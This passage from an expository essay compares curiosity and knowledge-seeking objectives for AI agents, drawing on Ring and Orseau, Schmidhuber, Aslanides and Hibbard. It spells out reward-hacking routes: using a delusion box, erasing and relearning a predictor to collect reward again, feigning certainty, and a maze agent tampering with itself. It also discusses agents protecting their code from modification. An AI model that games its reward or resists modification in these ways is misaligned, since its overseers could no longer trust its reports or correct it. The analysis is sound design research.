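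*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes a related way to train a language model, using its own confidence as the reward and no correct answers. Unlike the log score, this reward doesn't compare a forecast with what happened, so a model can score well by being confidently wrong. The designers' training procedure changes the model's parameters, and the model doesn't choose those changes.

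Equation 14 mostly delays the dark room problem. Once the agent has learned everything within reach, the first term is zero everywhere and only the penalty for randomness remains, so the agent prefers the least random place it can find. Furutanpey and Dustdar intend this, and say that surprise minimisation emerges when there is no more information to gain.

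## Objectives that keep an agent learning

A prediction-seeking agent can still be better off in a world it finds easy to predict, even if its designer subtracts a baseline from its score or scores only forecasts that nobody reads. To keep the agent learning, the designer therefore has to reward something besides accuracy. Furutanpey and Dustdar's agent leaves the dark room because part of its reward is for information, and other researchers have stopped using accuracy as the reward altogether.

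### Rewarding the agent for ruling out worlds

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent runs on the same recursion as the prediction-seeking agent, with a different utility and horizon:

(15) u(h) = −ρ(h), with w(t, k) = 1 if k − t = m, and 0 otherwise

Here ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs consistent with the history, so the agent's utility rises as its observations rule programs out. Only the utility m steps ahead counts, so the agent tries to learn as much as possible by then, however badly it predicts on the way.

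This agent would press the button that the prediction-seeking agent never touched. The dead world has weight 2/3 and the wired world 1/3. If the agent only waits, both worlds stay possible and its utility is −1. If it presses, it finds out which world it is in, and its expected utility is −(2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) = −5/9.

With this horizon, however, the agent could put off pressing forever if it broke ties in favour of waiting. Pressing now and pressing just before the step that counts are both worth −5/9, and that step moves forward as the agent does. The versions that Aslanides describes avoid this by counting every step and giving later ones less weight, so an early discovery is worth more than a late one.

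Orseau developed the agent further in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He proved that it is asymptotically optimal for a class of horizons, meaning that in the long run it does as well as an agent in the same situation that knows the true world. A journal article of the same name describes the agent as halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI, because it acts but needs no teacher to set its rewards.

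### Why the delusion box has little to offer

Ring and Orseau's Statement 4 is that the fully informed knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". The argument reverses the one for the prediction-seeking agent:

1. The agent chose the box's program, so it already knows what a working box will output.
2. That output can't rule out any world that contains a working box. The remaining weight therefore never falls below the combined weight of those worlds.
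3. Observations of the inner environment can rule out some of those worlds too, until little more than the true one is left.

With the weights used earlier, an agent that always uses the box can never get the remaining weight below 2^−20, while one that watches the world could bring it close to 2^−1000. The word "consistently" allows occasional use, such as to find out how the box works. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly, but their argument covers only the informed agent.

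In the MIRI interview, Orseau explained that an agent can fake a reward but can't give itself new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own inputs. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, though he wasn't completely sure.

The exact formula affects how the agent handles risk. Suppose a safe plan is certain to leave a weight of 2^−20, about one part in a million, while a risky plan has a 99% chance of leaving 2^−100 and a 1% chance of leaving 2^−10. The risky plan leaves about ten times as much weight on average, so an agent that follows Equation 15 chooses the safe one. If the designer used −log₂ ρ(h) instead, which counts the bits of surprise so far, the safe plan would be worth 20 and the risky one about 99 on average, so the agent would choose the risky one. Aslanides writes that the logarithmic agent "loves rare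 events", and its utility has no upper limit.

### When the world can damage the knowledge-seeker

Statement 7 concerns a fully informed knowledge-seeking agent whose code the world can overwrite. Ring and Orseau say that this agent, unlike the reward-seeking agent, "cannot be reduced to a survival agent".

They argue this for a simpler, related agent that seeks surprise, scoring 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each correct one. They assume that after the world had modified this agent, it would see only predictable 0s, so it can score only while its code is intact. But an intact agent still has to find something surprising, so it scores nothing in a safe, empty room, where a survival agent would get a perfect score.

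The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code so it can keep choosing informative actions. The danger to its code makes it "somewhat more timorous", in Ring and Orseau's words, but it keeps investigating the world. They conclude that such an agent may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents they consider that behaves as designed.

An agent can behave as designed without being useful or safe. This agent values observations only for the possible worlds they rule out. If two experiments would rule out the same worlds but one would injure a bystander, the agent has no reason to prefer the safer one.

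The agent's reason to keep its code also depends on what it would observe after losing that code. If a simpleton would observe a complex, noisy world, the observations would keep ruling out programs without any help from the agent. By Equation 15, the agent would then lose little by becoming a simpleton, so it would have little reason to protect its code.

The utility in Equation 15, like the log score, is never above zero, so it gives the agent a reason to end its inputs, although Ring and Orseau don't discuss this. A designer could fix this by using 1 − ρ(h), which would make stopping as bad as never learning. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a related weakness. If the probabilities add up to less than one and nobody rescales them, a knowledge-seeking agent may fail to seek knowledge even in a deterministic world.

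### The noisy television

A bigger problem is that Equation 15 doesn't distinguish knowledge from noise. Every random pattern of television static is a surprise and rules out the programs that predicted something else. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds. In a noisy world, it might stare at the screen forever, which he said one could well call self-delusion.

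The later version of the agent values changes in its beliefs instead of surprises. Let w be the weights it gives to the possible worlds, and let Ent measure how uncertain those weights are, in bits. Its utility is then the information gain:

(16) u(hao) = Ent(w after h) − Ent(w after hao)

The two quantities are closely related:

(17) expected surprise = expected information gain + expected noise

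The noise is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which world it was in. A comparison of coins shows the difference. One coin is known to be fair. Another lands the same way up 90% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which way and thinks both equally likely. The television shows one of 16 equally likely patterns at random. For a single observation, in bits:

| What the agent observes | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
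|---|---|---|
| A constant signal of its own choosing | 0 | 0 |
| A coin it knows to be fair | 1 | 0 |
| A coin with an unknown 90% bias | 1 | 0.53 |
| The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 |
| The detuned television | 4 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise, known as an entropy-seeking agent, picks the television. It values both coins equally for one flip, but over a hundred flips it prefers the fair coin, which yields 100 bits of surprise while the biased coin yields about 48. An agent that seeks information gain never chooses the fair coin when it could learn something elsewhere. It flips the biased coin until it is nearly sure of the bias and then loses interest, having gained almost 1 bit of information in total.

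This protection works only if the agent's hypotheses include the possibility that the coin is random. In Ring and Orseau's framework, every candidate world is a deterministic program, so the noise term in Equation 17 is always zero. Information gain then equals surprise, and each flip of the fair coin appears to give the agent one bit of information.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent of this kind and applies it to all computable worlds, including noisy ones. The paper shows that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it couldn't escape from. A trap where nothing ever changes would attract a prediction-seeking agent, but a knowledge-seeking agent would have nothing more to learn there.

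They also show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. AIXI generally doesn't learn this, and neither did the survival agent that stopped trying its dangerous action. Orseau also expected the new agent to study one source of information for a while, explore elsewhere, and come back later, rather than be a "monomaniac".

### What the experiments found

Agents that seek information gain predate these proofs. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) trained a learner to choose actions that maximised its expected information gain in environments that behaved randomly. In some, it explored much faster than a learner that acted at random.

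Aslanides compared three knowledge-seeking agents in a 10-by-10 maze. Two sought entropy, one using minus the probability of each observation as its utility and the other using minus the logarithm of that probability. The third sought information gain. When the maze contained a source of random observations, both entropy-seeking agents got "hooked on noise" and didn't explore, while the third agent explored normally.

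Aslanides also ran the agents in a maze whose only random element was a dispenser that gave out rewards 75% of the time. When the agents modelled each tile separately, the information-gain agent again explored far more than the entropy-seekers. It had visited every reachable tile well before step 200, but at that point it still had a little to learn about them. When the agents instead assumed a single dispenser at an unknown place, the entropy-seekers collected more reward on average than a reward-seeking agent did, and Aslanides had no good explanation for this.

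In another of his demonstrations, a reward-seeking agent could tamper with itself. It searched the maze for the dispenser until a "self-modification" tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then went straight to the tile. From then on, everything it observed carried the maximum reward, and it stopped doing anything useful.

These worlds are small, and the designers gave the agents models that suited them. The results confirm that the formulas behave as the theory predicts, but a real system may be unable to calculate its information gain accurately, as Furutanpey and Dustdar found with their neural networks in 2026.

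### Curiosity as an addition

A designer can keep an agent exploring without giving up its original goal. Aslanides describes BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that normally pursues reward. At each decision, it calculates how much information it could gain by exploring. If that exceeds a threshold, it explores for a while before going back to reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring.

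The same rule would work for the agent with the button and the lamp. Pressing the button would give it about 0.92 bits of information. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, it would press once, learn which world it was in, and return to collecting hits. An agent with a delusion box would likewise observe the world outside the box from time to time, as long as it still had enough to learn there.

But the agent would follow the rule without valuing what it learned. If it could edit its code, it would have the same reason to delete the rule as an agent forced to press the button at random, because each look outside means fewer correct predictions.

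### Rewarding improvement

An agent can also get its reward from becoming a better predictor. In his early work on artificial curiosity, in 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber rewarded an agent for its prediction errors, assuming that a predictor improves where it makes mistakes. In 1991, he pointed out that such an agent would keep returning to noise, where it makes errors but can't improve, so he rewarded improvement instead. The new agent learned to expect that noise would not change its predictor much in the long run.

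Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, states the idea in terms of data compression. A good predictor can store a history compactly, because it only needs to record what it would have got wrong. The agent keeps its whole history and gets a reward for each bit it saves by finding a better description:

(18) reward = bits needed by the old predictor − bits needed by the new one, for the same history

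His example is the law of gravity, which takes a few symbols to write down and shortens the description of every falling apple. A smaller example is a record of 100 alternating heads and tails. A predictor that has missed the pattern needs 100 bits to store it. If a better predictor needs only 10 bits, all for the rule, the agent's reward is the 90 bits saved. After that, the stream gives no more reward, however well the agent predicts it.

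The agent therefore finds a dark room and a screen of white noise equally boring, because it soon predicts the dark perfectly and can never compress the noise. It looks for things it can't predict yet but expects it can learn.

What counts as noise depends on the learner. Schmidhuber notes that the digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program computes them all. Such a learner would ignore a source of real regularities because it couldn't find them. He also sets aside the possibility of curiosity harming the agent.

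The delusion box is more tempting to this agent than to an ideal knowledge-seeker. An ideal agent can work out everything a program will output, so nothing from the box is new to it. A limited agent could program the box to print the results of a long calculation and then spend years finding patterns in them. It would keep learning, but about mathematics rather than the world outside the box.

### Erasing what it has learned

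If the agent can also rewrite its code, it may be able to earn the same reward twice. Suppose it gets one point for each percentage point its error rate on a task falls. If the rate falls from 50% to 10%, it earns 40 points. If it then erases what it learned, its error rate goes back to 50%, and it can earn another 40 points by learning the task again. This is an inference from the reward rule, not one of Schmidhuber's results.

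Whether erasing pays depends on how the designer keeps the accounts:

| What the designer counts | Learn once and keep it | Learn ten times, erasing in between |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements only | 40 | 400 |
| Improvements minus losses | 40 | 40 |
| Improvements on the best result so far | 40 | 40 |

Schmidhuber describes rewarding the agent whenever its compressor improves, which is closest to a rule that counts only improvements. Under such a rule, the agent would erase what it had learned and relearn it for as long as this brought more reward than learning something new. It would do so even if it judged the change by its present goal, because that goal is to collect improvements. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out either, since it assumes that utility doesn't depend on the agent's modifications.

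Subtracting points when predictions get worse removes the gain from erasing and relearning, because each erasure loses exactly as many points as relearning earns back. With discounting, the agent ends up with a net loss, because the loss comes before the gain. Rewarding only predictions that beat the agent's previous best also works, provided the agent can't reset that record. This rule deters erasure less once nothing is left to learn, because the agent then loses no points by erasing its predictor.

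Some measures of learning reward forgetting directly. The 1991 system rewarded the agent according to how much its predictor was likely to change in the long run. Storck and colleagues' 1995 method used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. That distance is positive for any change in beliefs, including forgetting. If an agent considering two possible worlds goes from 50% to 90% confidence in one of them, it earns 0.53 bits. If it could then reset itself to 50%, it would earn another 0.74 bits. Equation 16 gives +0.53 and −0.53 for the same two changes, so the total reward is zero.

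The two measures have the same average for an agent that only learns from evidence, so the designer can use either. The choice matters once the agent can edit its beliefs, but even Equation 16 is then unsafe. An agent that considers 1,024 worlds equally likely could declare itself certain of one and immediately gain 10 bits, the most it could ever gain in total from honest research.

An even easier option for an entropy-seeking agent scored by its current predictor would be to install a predictor that assigns almost all probability to the next input being 1, and then feed itself only 0s. Every observation would then be highly surprising, even behind the delusion box.

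Scoring a fixed predictor would prevent all of these tricks, because the agent would have nothing to erase except the history. Schmidhuber tells designers to store all the raw data permanently, which protects the history. But with that safeguard alone, an agent could still erase its predictor and relearn everything from the stored data, without making new observations.

### Scoring the world instead of the inputs

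Hibbard's model-based utility functions leave the goal open and change what the agent applies it to. The utility depends on the state of the world as the agent infers it, in two steps:

(19) q* = the program that best explains the history, allowing for its prior weight

(20) u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q*) u*(h, z)

First, the agent finds the most probable model of its world, q*. It then uses u* to score each sequence of internal states z that the model could have gone through, and averages the scores, weighted by probability.

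One of Hibbard's examples is in effect a prediction-seeking agent. A variable in the world keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point when its guess matches the variable's next value. It can also overwrite what it observes, which stands in for the delusion box. The table adds what the same agent would get if its inputs were scored instead:

| What the agent does | Score per step, matching its inputs | Score per step, matching the world |
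|---|---|---|
| Watches the variable | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Overwrites its observations | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent scored on how well it predicts its inputs chooses to blind itself, but one scored on how well it predicts a variable in the world keeps watching, because it foresees that it would otherwise lose track of the variable and have to guess.

In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a hidden variable that it can infer from two variables it observes. The variables follow a fixed cycle with a 1% chance of an error at each step. While the agent watches, it always knows the hidden value. If it blinded itself, the errors would add up, and after 100 steps it would be right only about 66% of the time. Hibbard proves that this agent will not overwrite its observations. The proof requires the history to include the agent's actions, because otherwise the agent couldn't account for having blinded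 itself.

Before it switches to this utility function, the agent needs a training period to learn how its world works. During training, it uses the delusion box to overwrite its observations for a few steps. When it stops, it finds that the cycle has usually continued as if nothing had happened. The agent learns from this that a world exists outside its inputs and keeps changing while they are overwritten.

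### What the model has to get right

The method requires designers to know something about the world in advance. They have to describe what they care about, and the agent has to find something in its model that fits the description. Hibbard says this is impossible if nobody knows anything about the environment. Even with some knowledge, he says, the description may match nothing in the model or several things. The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair, though he considers this a much simpler failure than wireheading.

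Using only the best model can also discourage the agent from investigating. Hibbard mentions a utility that is 1 when a person called John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has two models. Smith is healthy in one, which has 60% of the weight, and incurably ill in the other, which has 40%. If the agent doesn't investigate, it relies on the first model and expects to score 1. If it orders a conclusive test, it expects to score only 0.6. An agent that averaged over both models would expect 0.6 either way, so it would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

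Hibbard himself points out that the agent may lose interest in observing a deterministic world. Once it has learned an accurate model, it can calculate what happens next without looking, so further observations add nothing to its score. It then has no reason to avoid the box or to check whether its model is still correct.

The method also doesn't stop an agent from making the world itself easier to predict. In Hibbard's examples, the agent's actions don't affect the variables it is scored on. If a prediction-seeking agent could stop those variables from changing, it would do so, and it would earn a perfect score with predictions that were in fact accurate.

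Hibbard's result on self-modification means that these agents don't need to change their utility functions if the environment can't read or alter their code. But he argues that an agent can't use its present model of the environment to judge a better one by looking ahead, so it has to compare models by how well they explain the past. An agent that could choose its model without this comparison would pick one in which it was already doing well.

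The table compares the objectives, assuming an agent that can control its inputs and edit its code:

| Objective | Does it make its inputs trivial? | Does it stop learning about the world? | Does it damage its predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | Yes | Yes, once ignorance costs it nothing | Only if the damage makes its inputs easier to predict |
| Ruling out worlds (Equation 15) | Not if its predictor is fixed | Yes, if it finds a source of noise | Yes, if its current predictor is scored |
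| Information gain (Equation 16) | No, while it can still learn | Only when nothing within reach is left to learn | Yes, if it can edit the beliefs that are scored |
| Improvement, ignoring losses | No, but it may set itself puzzles | Possibly, if relearning pays better | Yes, repeatedly |
| Improvement minus losses | No, but it may set itself puzzles | Possibly, if the puzzles pay better | No, because erasing gains it nothing |
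| Correct predictions about the inferred world | Not with the box, but it may simplify the world | Yes, in a deterministic world it has learned | Yes, if it can choose its own model |
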